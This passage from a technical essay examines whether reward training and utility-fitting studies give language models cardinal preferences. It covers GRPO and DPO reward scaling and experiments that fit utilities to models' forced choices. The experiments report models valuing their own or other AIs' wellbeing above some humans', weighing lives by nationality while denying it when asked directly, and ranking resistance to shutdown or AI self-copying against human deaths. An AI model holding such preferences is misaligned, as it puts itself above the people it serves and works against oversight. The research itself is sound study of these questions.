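and Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses to that prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy to the judgments directly, again with a free shift for each prompt.

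The shift is harmless because it leaves the ranking of whole policies unchanged, but the multiplier is a problem. Bradley–Terry puts every prompt on one scale, but the unit of that scale is how consistently people choose. Whitfill and Slocum object that the model assigns about the same value to fixing an obvious spelling mistake as to replacing dangerous health advice with accurate information, because nearly everyone prefers the better response in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one judgment for each pair of responses, so they don't show how often people prefer one response to the other.

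Reward models produce scores that are partly comparable across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt. For all six reward models in their main test, the responses selected this way were less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise comparisons, which don't determine a prompt's average score, so those models must have acquired useful averages some other way. But the average is a shift b(x), which applies equally to every response to prompt x. It helps identify which prompts have good responses, but doesn't determine how much a gain on one prompt matters compared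 with a gain on another.

Labellers could also compare responses to different prompts, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes. It notes that the theory doesn't require the prompts to match. With such comparisons, the rewards for each prompt could no longer be shifted independently, but the unit of reward would still depend on how consistently labellers choose.

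### How GRPO removes the scale

For tasks with checkable answers, developers often use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model produces a group of responses to one prompt, and a program or reward model gives each response a reward Rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each response,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

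Suppose a developer considers a correct diagnosis a hundred times as important as a working patch and sets the rewards in that ratio. The model makes four attempts at each task, and two succeed.

| | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Triage | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 50 | 50 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −50, −50, 50, 50 |

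With the division, changing the triage rewards from 0 and 1 to 0 and 100 does not change the update. The same holds for any context-dependent rescaling, because the shift b(x) cancels in the subtraction and the factor a(x) cancels in the division.

GRPO's normalization preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards within a group. If the triage rewards are 0, 1 and 4, the second gap is still three times the first. With only two responses, the advantages are always −1 and 1 unless the rewards tie, because the mean lies halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that only the sign of the difference remains in this case.

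GRPO weights prompts by how often the model succeeds, rather than by the scale of the developer's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive these weights for rewards of 0 and 1 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G responses to a prompt are correct, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, it is proportional to the square of that number. A prompt with one correct response in eight therefore counts 66% as much as a prompt with four, or 44% as much without the division. If all eight responses fail, the update is zero, however important the task is.

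For large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the sum over prompts of 2·arcsin√p(x), where p(x) is the success rate, instead of the sum of p(x). Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. An extra percentage point of success counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)). If the model succeeds in 50% of coding attempts and 90% of triage attempts, a point in triage counts 1.7 times as much as a point in coding. If triage reaches 99% while coding stays at 50%, a point in triage counts five times as much as a point in coding.

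No assignment of utilities to responses fits this objective. A policy that always succeeds at coding and succeeds half the time at triage scores 4.71, as does a policy that does the reverse. An even mixture of the two succeeds 75% of the time at each task but scores 4.19. Under the independence axiom, the mixture would be exactly as good as either policy. So even a model that had fully adopted this objective would not maximise expected utility over its responses.

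### Variants without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this weighting a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and a division by response length. Under Dr. GRPO, the triage advantages in the table's example are a hundred times as large as the coding advantages, as the developer intended.

Most tests of the change use the same reward of 0 or 1 for every prompt, so they measure accuracy and stability but cannot show whether training reflects differences in importance. In the paper's own tests on mathematics, Dr. GRPO preserved accuracy and made wrong answers shorter, though the shortening probably came more from the second change. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that dropping the division by the standard deviation helped on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones. On easy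 problems, nearly all the rewards in a group are the same, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes the updates unstable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters for 80 steps and found that the change made no more difference than running the same method twice.

The size of rewards matters more when they take many values. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which used a Bradley–Terry reward model, no longer dividing rewards by their standard deviation raised the win rate on creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies noise when several responses are about equally good. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. The division made the probabilities worse but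 had no significant effect on how often the model's top choice was right. Good probabilities therefore depended on the sizes of the rewards, although a ranking of answers was enough for accuracy.

Dropping the division can worsen results when training involves several goals or tasks. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Without the division, average accuracy fell slightly, from 30.18% to 29.26%, but the share of responses in the correct format fell from 76.33% to zero. According to *GoLongRL* (2026), dropping the division exposes differences in reward scale between tasks, which can reduce performance. It therefore normalises rewards within each task, so a reward of 100 for a diagnosis would again count no more than a reward of 1 for a patch. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) gives tasks explicit weights, but raises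 them for the tasks the model does worst on. In these cases, developers set the exchange rate between tasks to balance training, not to reflect how much each task matters.

A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, which worked best in *Tricks or Traps?*. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) points out that only dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation adapts the scaling to that prompt. Dividing by a batch-wide factor preserves the ratio of 100 between triage and coding within a batch. It removes only the common unit, which is arbitrary in a cardinal utility anyway.

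### Why rankings cannot always select the best policy

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about rankings covers any amount of data in which labellers say only which of two responses to a prompt is better. No algorithm that relies on such data will pick the most preferred policy for every set of available policies and every developer whose preferences satisfy the four axioms. The proof needs only two prompts:

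1. Take two policies that differ only on prompts x₁ and x₂. The first policy is better on x₁ and the second is better on x₂.
2. Take two developers who have the same preferences within every prompt. One cares more about x₁ and prefers the first policy, while the other cares more about x₂ and prefers the second.
3. Both developers answer every comparison in the same way, so the algorithm receives the same data and picks the same policy for both. It is wrong for one of them.

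Policies 1 and 2 from the earlier comparison are such a pair for two developers whose multipliers on coding are 5 and 1. These developers agree even about gambles within each prompt, so measuring a separate cardinal scale for every prompt would not help either. The theorem doesn't establish how often an algorithm will go wrong. If most improvements matter about equally, treating them alike may usually give the right answer.

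### Asking people what an improvement is worth

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If value is linear in money, the payment w equals r(x, y′) − r(x, y), where y′ is the better response. Their method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), trains the policy to minimise the square of

β·log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − w.

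Fitting a reward function to the payments and maximising its average provably finds the best available policy if the data cover every pair of responses. Because money is the common scale for comparing preferences across prompts, a dollar must be worth the same to the labeller whichever prompt it is spent on.

Whitfill and Slocum published more than 25,000 such judgments from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than making a simple choice. In one judgment, the labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures at 6.34. In another, the value of a slightly fuller explanation of the term "nuclear family" was 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which preserves the ratios between that person's amounts for different prompts. The amounts are hypothetical, since nobody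 paid anything, and labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

The test closest to the theorem used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which whole policy they preferred. CDPO favoured the policy they preferred more often than DPO did. A second test used the published judgments to train a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the results of both tests.

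| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the preferred policy (401 cases) | 83.29% | 90.27% |
| The same, where the methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.33% | 91.67% |
| Favoured the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
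| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.80% | 5.9% |

The first result is the most direct evidence that strength of preference improves the choice between policies. But Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the gain. DPO's 83% also suggests that weighing every comparison equally was often good enough. In the second test, CDPO got about as many comparisons right as DPO, but did better on the important ones and worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for this test, and both models lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time.

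A further test used labels from an existing reward model, so the strengths of preference were correct by construction. CDPO achieved a mean reward about 50% higher than DPO's. Together the tests suggest that training can use information about strength when developers supply it. They don't show that the resulting model would weigh a patch against a diagnosis in the same way when choosing between them.

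### Trade-offs that nobody specified

Training can also create exchange rates without any data about importance. All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that improves coding may harm triage. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may reflect poor generalisation rather than a trade-off. Where prompts do compete, the result depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the dataset contains. Adding coding prompts has much the same effect as raising the multiplier on coding.

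The penalty for departing from the starting model has a similar effect, because β is the same in every context. With β equal to 1, a reward difference of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the better response by 9. Multiplying the coding rewards by 5 would raise that factor to about 59,000 in coding and leave it unchanged in triage. The policy therefore depends on the relative scale of the rewards across contexts, since they are all traded off against departure from the starting model. But if the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry model, that scale still measures how consistently people choose. Some developers also drop the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets β to zero, on the grounds that a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves.

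Shared parameters and a common penalty affect how good the model becomes at each task, which is different from what it would choose. A model with ten times as much practice at coding may be better at it without being disposed to sacrifice a diagnosis for a software patch.

Long tasks with one final reward are more likely to produce such a disposition, because the model itself makes the trade-off. In the earlier example, the model chooses within one session between a full pass with a referral and a partial pass with a correct diagnosis. If the final reward is the sum of the two outcomes' utilities, GRPO gives the first plan an advantage of −1 and the second an advantage of 1. Multiplying the coding utilities by 5 swaps these advantages. GRPO's division by the standard deviation no longer cancels the multiplier, because one reward covers both tasks.

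The developer need not have chosen that multiplier. If the reward is a user's rating of the whole session, the multiplier depends on how that user weighed the patch against the diagnosis, and it may differ from user to user. GRPO also gives every part of a response the same advantage, so the model needs many varied sessions before training can separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the diagnosis. Training covers only the trade-offs that arise in those sessions. For example, a model that has learned to give up a full pass for a correct diagnosis has had no training on how either compares with a better translation.

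## Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Since 2025, several research groups have estimated language models' utilities by having the models choose between pairs of options thousands of times and finding the numbers that best predict the choices. These numbers always have a scale because the statistical model used to fit them assumes one. To tell whether the language model's preferences also have a scale, we need to know which features of its choices the numbers predict.

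### From choices to numbers

One common statistical model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In his model, the value of an option varies from one choice to the next. Option A's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², option B's follows one with mean μ_B and variance σ_B², and the chooser picks whichever value happens to be higher. If the two vary independently, the probability of choosing A is

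P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Researchers search for the means and variances that best match the observed choices, and treat the mean μ as the option's utility.

The *logit* model assumes a slightly different distribution of noise and gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(μ_A − μ_B)/s]),

where s is the amount of noise. This is the earlier model of choice frequencies with a sensitivity of 1/s, and setting s to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model.

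Thurstone's model, like the logit model, cannot separate the size of the utilities from the amount of noise. In the second row of this table, the utilities and the spread of the noise are both twice as large as in the first, so the variances are four times as large.

| | μ_A | μ_B | Each variance | Root of the summed variances | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | Φ(1/1) = 84% |
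| Doubled | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Φ(2/2) = 84% |

The two descriptions predict the same choices for every pair of options, so researchers fix the unit by convention. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an online essay that fits utilities to a model's choices between tasks, sets the probability that the model chooses task A over task B to Φ(μ_A − μ_B). A utility gap of 1 then means the model chooses the task with the higher utility 84% of the time.

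The doubling leaves the ratios between utility gaps unchanged, and a cardinal utility needs only those ratios. But the ratios depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 90% of the time and C over D 99.9% of the time. The second gap is 2.4 times the first in Thurstone's model with equal variances, and 3.1 times the first in the logit model. Further choices could be used to test the two models, but their predictions are close. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that A will beat C 92% of the time, and the logit model predicts 91%. It would take about two thousand repetitions of that question to tell the two models apart.

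### How much near-certain choices reveal

A model that always makes the same choice reveals even less about distances. If it chooses A over B 20 times out of 20, the best-fitting gap between their utilities is infinite. A model with less than an 86% chance of choosing A would do this less than 5% of the time, so the gap is probably above 1.1 units of noise, but it could be 2 units or 200.

Researchers can get around this by comparing options that are close in value and adding up the differences. This works only if the noise is the same across the comparisons, which may not be true if some options concern coding and others medicine.

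Choice modellers face the same problem when they compare data sets, such as survey answers and actual purchases. In 1993 the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described a way to handle it. Suppose a logit model gives a bug a utility of −2 and an hour of work −1 when fitted to one set of choices, and −6 and −3 when fitted to another. A bug is as bad as two hours of work in both sets, but the utilities in the second are three times as large. The analyst first fits one model to both sets, allowing the utilities to differ only by a common multiplier. If this model fits almost as well as two separate ones, the analyst concludes that preferences are the same up to scale, and then tests whether the multiplier differs from 1.

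Choice modellers usually interpret the multiplier as a difference in noise, but the fitted numbers would be the same if the chooser cared three times as much about both bugs and hours in the second setting. The method can therefore detect a change in the exchange rate between bugs and hours from one context to another, but it can't separate the context-dependent factor a(x) from noise.

### Order in the choices of 23 models

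In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models from 2023 and 2024. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. To save effort, they used only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, mostly choosing outcomes that had close estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

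Mazeika and colleagues then tested the fitted utilities on pairs left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy tended to be higher for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (correlation 0.76). The largest models had preference cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The researchers also trained linear predictors of utility on the internal activations of three Llama models. The predicted utilities were little better than chance at reproducing the choices of the smallest model (1 billion parameters), but nearly as good as the directly fitted utilities for the largest (70 billion).

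These results are good evidence that the larger models' answers rank outcomes in a consistent order. They are little evidence of how far apart the outcomes are in utility, because the accuracy test counts only whether the fitted utilities put the right outcome first. Cubing every utility would keep the order and leave the score at 92.0%. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that preferences of this kind determine utilities only up to an increasing transformation.

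Their evidence for completeness is weaker. They point out that larger models choose more consistently. GPT-4o gives its more common answer 90.3% of the time on average. The random model scores 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. But an agent can be indifferent between many options and still have complete preferences, and a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap.

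A gap in a model's preferences could produce the same answers that Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. GPT-4o chooses a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but when asked to choose between the car and $3,000, it answers "A" whichever option comes first. They argue that models use "always A" or "always B" to express indifference, and show that averaging over both orders improves the fit for many models. To tell indifference from a gap, one would have to change the sum slightly. If GPT-4o clearly prefers $3,500 to $2,500 but answers "A" whenever either sum is paired with the car, it cannot be indifferent in both cases, and its preferences are incomplete.

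Thurstone's model could still fit those answers, because it gives each outcome its own variance. If the two sums have means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.3, and the car has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, the larger sum beats the smaller one 99% of the time, while the car nearly ties with both. A high variance may therefore mean that the language model's valuation of the car is noisy, or that the language model has no settled way to compare cars with money.

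### Rankings that change with the order of the options

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for an ordering without first averaging the answers. They wrote one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty, and asked which of two violations was morally worse. They gave six sets of descriptions, of decreasing severity, to five models with the options in both orders. This produced 60 sets of 21 choices, one choice for each pair of principles. They took the choice probabilities directly from the model's first output token, so there was no sampling error. The table shows how many of these 60 sets met each of three requirements.

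| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| A single ranking agrees with every choice at least half the time | 36 |
| A single ranking agrees with every choice at least 90% of the time | 8 |
| The model could be drawing at random from a mixture of rankings | 13 |

The first result is far above chance, since only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking if coin tosses settled the 21 choices. GPT-5.2 met the first requirement in 10 of its 12 sets and had six of the eight sets that met the strict one. DeepSeek V3.2 met the first in nine sets and the strict one in none, so it usually had a ranking but followed it loosely.

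The third requirement bears directly on fitted utilities. In both Thurstone's model and the logit model, each choice comes from randomly varying values, and any set of values puts the options in some order. Choices that fit either model exactly must therefore also fit a mixture of rankings, and at least 47 of the 60 sets do not. For any three options x, y and z, a mixture requires

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

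A set can fail this condition only slightly, as when probabilities of 99.9%, 99.9% and 99% give a total of 1.008. A fitted utility may therefore still predict most choices in a set that fails, as it does for GPT-4o.

A more worrying problem is that the rankings depended on which option came first. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the options changed a model's ranking or how its choices failed to form one. For one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second least bad in the other. A bias towards one position can even create a ranking. If the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always answered "1" would make perfectly transitive choices, and reversing the options would reverse its ranking.

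Averaging can also create a ranking that none of the original choices had. In this example, the model's preferences form a cycle whichever order the options are presented in.

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 60% | 40% | x beats y, y beats z, z beats x |
| Reversed order | 40% | 45% | 90% | y beats x, x beats z, z beats y |
| Average | 65% | 52.5% | 65% | x beats y, y beats z, x beats z |

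Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets. For four of the five models, the averaged answers fitted a single ranking and also a mixture of rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had not fitted a mixture in any individual set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged answers didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

Some of this instability may be reasonable, since the six sets describe different acts and a mild act of disloyalty need not rank where a severe one does. Those differences do not justify the effect of reversing the options. *Utility Engineering* averages over both orders, which removes a simple preference for one position. But every real prompt lists its options in one order, so the average may not describe any of the choices the model makes. However, Wasson and colleagues tested models with their reasoning turned off, and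 models that can deliberate before answering may be more consistent.

### Gambles as a test of scale

Choices involving lotteries provide better evidence about the distances between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other options, and fitted a utility to each lottery. They compared this utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with MMLU scores was −0.87. When the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election, the correlation was −0.68.

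This test depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the fit gives $0 a utility of 0, $100 a utility of 2, and a 50-50 lottery between them a utility of 1, which is the average of its outcomes. Squaring the utilities keeps their order, but the lottery stays at 1 while the average rises to 2. If the spacing that Thurstone's model derives from noise also predicts how a language model values gambles, two different ways of measuring a cardinal scale agree.

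But the error can also shrink because models get better at ranking outcomes. Any model that places an even lottery between its two prizes is wrong by at most half the gap between them, and one that places it there at random is wrong by a quarter of the gap on average. Weak models may have larger errors because they sometimes rank a lottery above its best prize or below its worst. A large error also wouldn't show that a model violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the model might maximise expected utility with utilities that differ from those implied by the noise in its choices.

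A related experiment used 20 short scenarios, each with two possible starting situations and two possible results. In one scenario, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he does not. If the better result has a utility of 1 and the worse one 0, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. More capable models came closer to this pattern, with a correlation of −0.56 between their error and their MMLU score. With unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the fit was much worse and did not improve with capability.

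Some of the paper's other checks are less likely to reveal changes in scale. Utilities fitted at different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, had correlations above 0.99. But a correlation stays the same if every utility doubles, and moderate changes in spacing barely affect it. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.99 with their square roots.

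Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, measured how often the decisions of several families of models complied with each of the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models complied more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers therefore used only reasoning models for detailed estimates of utility, mainly Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters.

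The researchers offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a certain sum and a known chance of a larger one. It switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble when their expected values were equal. Because the model chose almost deterministically, its mistakes reveal almost nothing about its utilities, but its point of indifference fixes their scale, as in the example of the traveller and her lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Assuming that a sum of x dollars has utility x^ρ, the researchers estimated that ρ was close to 1, which makes $100 worth about twice as much as $50 to the model. They also found almost no distortion of the stated probabilities.

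This is the clearest sign of a cardinal scale in these experiments, but it covers one good in one kind of question. The model may be treating the question as an arithmetic problem whose answer is the expected value. In one published example, the larger Qwen3-8B had to say whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned at length that it is an AI and cannot receive money, and tried to work out which answer the user expected. When Qwen3-4B was told to act as if it felt fear, it almost never gambled, and its estimated ρ fell below 1. Rescaling alone could not produce this change, as in the life insurance example.

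Qwen3-4B also departed from expected utility in ways that matter for coherence arguments. It strongly preferred a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds, although an agent with no reason to expect either result of the second gamble would be indifferent. On average, it also said it would pay more for an object than it would accept to sell it. An agent that repeatedly buys a mug for $10 and sells it for $8 loses $2 each time. People usually do the opposite, which can make them miss good trades but does not expose them to a money pump. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to name generous prices. The model only answered questions about prices, so it remains open whether it would keep making such trades as it lost money.

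### Token probabilities as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid the problem of near-certain choices by examining the model's logits, the internal scores it gives every possible next token. The model chooses token i with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ), where uᵢ is the token's logit and τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster show that this is equivalent to adding Gumbel-distributed noise with scale τ to every logit and picking the token with the highest total. The logit model of choice assumes the same kind of noise.

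When researchers can read the logits, they no longer have to infer gaps from rare mistakes. At a temperature of 1, a 99.9% preference corresponds to a gap of 6.9 and a 99.99% preference to a gap of 9.2, though 20 samples would usually look the same in both cases. But the equivalence holds for any prompt, including nonsense, so it does not show that the logits measure preferences. Buchanan and Foster therefore assume a relationship between logits and utility and test its implications. For prompt x, they write

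uᵢ(x) = κ·Vᵢ(x) + ζ(x),

where V is the utility, κ is a positive number and ζ(x) is a shift common to all the options. Choices between the options depend on κ/τ, which Buchanan and Foster call the effective scale. An observer who knows the temperature still cannot separate κ from V.

Here κ corresponds to the multiplier a(x), and ζ(x) to the free shift b(x). Buchanan and Foster assume that κ is the same for every prompt so that they can compare utility gaps across prompts. This amounts to assuming a common scale across contexts, so the logits cannot then be evidence that one exists.

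Buchanan and Foster's experiments suggest that the assumption is doubtful even within a single type of task. Twelve models chose between investments with given average returns and standard deviations, such as a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, respected dominance, and responded smoothly to small changes. But moving an option within the list could change its estimated value, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their intensity is not.

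Adding the third investment would never reverse a choice if it only changed κ, because it would multiply every logit gap by the same factor. If moving an option reverses a close choice, the move must have changed the gap in some other way, such as by adding a bonus for the first position. In both cases, the size of a logit gap depends partly on how the question presents the options.

In the same experiments, every model was averse to risk, though to different degrees. This finding depends less on the unit of the logits, because one can measure risk aversion by finding where a model's choice changes. Suppose a model values an investment at its average return minus c times its variance. In the example, the riskier investment adds 0.07 to the return and 0.03 to the variance, so the model chooses the safer one when c exceeds about 2.3. Here c is the amount of return the model would give up to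 reduce the variance by one unit, and it does not depend on κ.

Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to follow this kind of utility function with specified levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. So a learned agent can acquire a fairly precise exchange rate when its training covers that trade-off. The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces an exchange rate between goods the model has never had to trade.

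### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates of this kind. For each good X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities N:

U_X(N) = a_X·ln N + b_X.

"Utility Engineering" then looks for quantities of two goods that have the same utility for a model. It reports that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The same model may deny preferring people from one country to those from another when asked directly.

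An exchange rate depends only on the order of a model's preferences. If a model is indifferent between 10 lives in one country and one in another, it remains indifferent after any increasing transformation of its utilities. But the estimated rate depends on the fitted curves. Suppose the slope a is 1 for American lives and 0.8 for Japanese lives, and the intercept b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. One Japanese life then has the same utility as 10 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives have the same utility as about 400 American lives. The rate falls from 10 to about 4, so a single number describes the trade-off only if the two curves have the same slope.

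The logarithmic scale is much less secure. It implies that going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. A model with this utility function would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100, although the gamble saves 50.5 people on average. But the fit would produce the same curve if the model valued every life equally and chose 10 over 1 as consistently as it chose 100 over 10. People judge quantities in much the same way, telling 10 dots from 20 about as easily as 100 from 200. Offering the model gambles over numbers of lives would help distinguish these explanations.

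The rates may also not measure how much the model values lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that their questions do not specify a starting point, so a model that believed cancer had already been cured might attach little value to the news of a cure. Similarly, a model might assume that a sick American would probably have received treatment anyway, and so regard the news that one has survived as a smaller improvement. The exchange rate would then partly reflect the model's beliefs about health care, which is again the problem of state-dependent utility. Mazeika and colleagues also point out that real-valued utilities cannot easily express absolute moral prohibitions. A model that had an absolute rule against ranking lives by nationality would still have to answer "A" or "B", and the fit would turn its answers into a rate.

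The rates could still matter, because a consistent bias in forced choices, whatever its source, could affect how a system allocates resources. But even if a curve fits the answers, the rates may not persist in other contexts or predict what models do.

Choices between tasks come closer to the problem of coding and triage. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes experiments in which a model chooses between two tasks and carries out the one it chose. The tasks come from a pool of 10,000 that includes mathematics problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. The model's choices show which task it would rather have, which its preferences between policies do not. But a model may prefer coding to triage and still care more about improving a diagnosis than about improving a patch. To measure that trade-off, each option would have to combine a coding result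 with a triage result, as policies 1 and 2 do.

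## Whether fitted utilities hold in other contexts and predict action

Utilities fitted to a model's answers describe how it answers one kind of question. A coherence argument can rely on them only if they also describe the model's choices in other contexts and the model acts on them.

### Fifty outcomes in five writing tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests whether a model's fitted utilities change when it makes the same choices during different writing tasks. Five models chose between every pair of 50 outcomes, such as preventing one death in South Asia this year, owing someone $10,000, saving 100 elephants from death, and stopping an attempt to shut the model down. Each model made these choices in five contexts. Four were writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script), and the fifth, called "neutral", contained only the question. The models could write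 up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice.

Each model compared 1,225 pairs of outcomes in each of five contexts, ten times in each order, making 122,500 choices in total. The researchers fitted Thurstone's model separately to each context and always set the utility of "no change" to 0.

The broad ranking barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts. But this figure mostly reflects outcomes that are far apart in any context, such as a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Outcomes of similar value changed rank more. To measure sampling error, the researchers refitted the utilities to 1,000 resampled sets of votes, and corrected for the large number of comparisons. On average, 21.9% of outcomes differed significantly in rank between two contexts, and 60.8% changed rank in at least one pair of contexts.

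An outcome can change rank without any change in its own utility, because when one outcome climbs ten places, ten others each fall by one. But many of the moves were larger. For Qwen3-30B, 29 of the 50 outcomes moved by at least five places. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking also changed on a safety question, which compared preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Claude ranked preventing the AI's self-copying and modification higher for six regions when it wrote school essays, for two when it wrote vlogs, and for none in the other contexts.

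These changes in rank are the study's best evidence that context does more than rescale utilities, since rescaling leaves every outcome in its place.

### Rescaling or a changed exchange rate

The researchers also measured how much exchange rates changed between contexts. For each pair of outcomes A and B, they calculated the absolute value of μ_A/μ_B in all five contexts and divided the largest value by the smallest. The median factor ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averaged 2.47 over the five models. For exchange rates between human life and large sums of money, the median factor was 1.89.

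The ratio μ_A/μ_B depends on how far apart the utilities are, and therefore on the assumed shape of the noise, whereas the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* depend only on the order of a model's preferences.

Because "no change" always has a utility of 0, rescaling cannot affect the ratio. The following example shows what can.

| Context | No change | Receiving $10,000 | Saving a life | Life divided by money |
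|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All utilities doubled | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Saving a life worth less | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only "no change" worse, by 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, resetting "no change" to 0 adds 1 to every other utility. The utility of saving a life still exceeds that of receiving $10,000 by 2, but the ratio between them has fallen from 3 to 2. A context that alters the model's view of the status quo can therefore change all the ratios, even if the model trades lives against money as before. Something like this seems to have happened to Mistral Small 4, which ranked "no change" much lower when it wrote Reddit posts. Using ratios of differences between other outcomes, such as (μ_A − μ_B)/(μ_C − μ_D), could avoid the problem.

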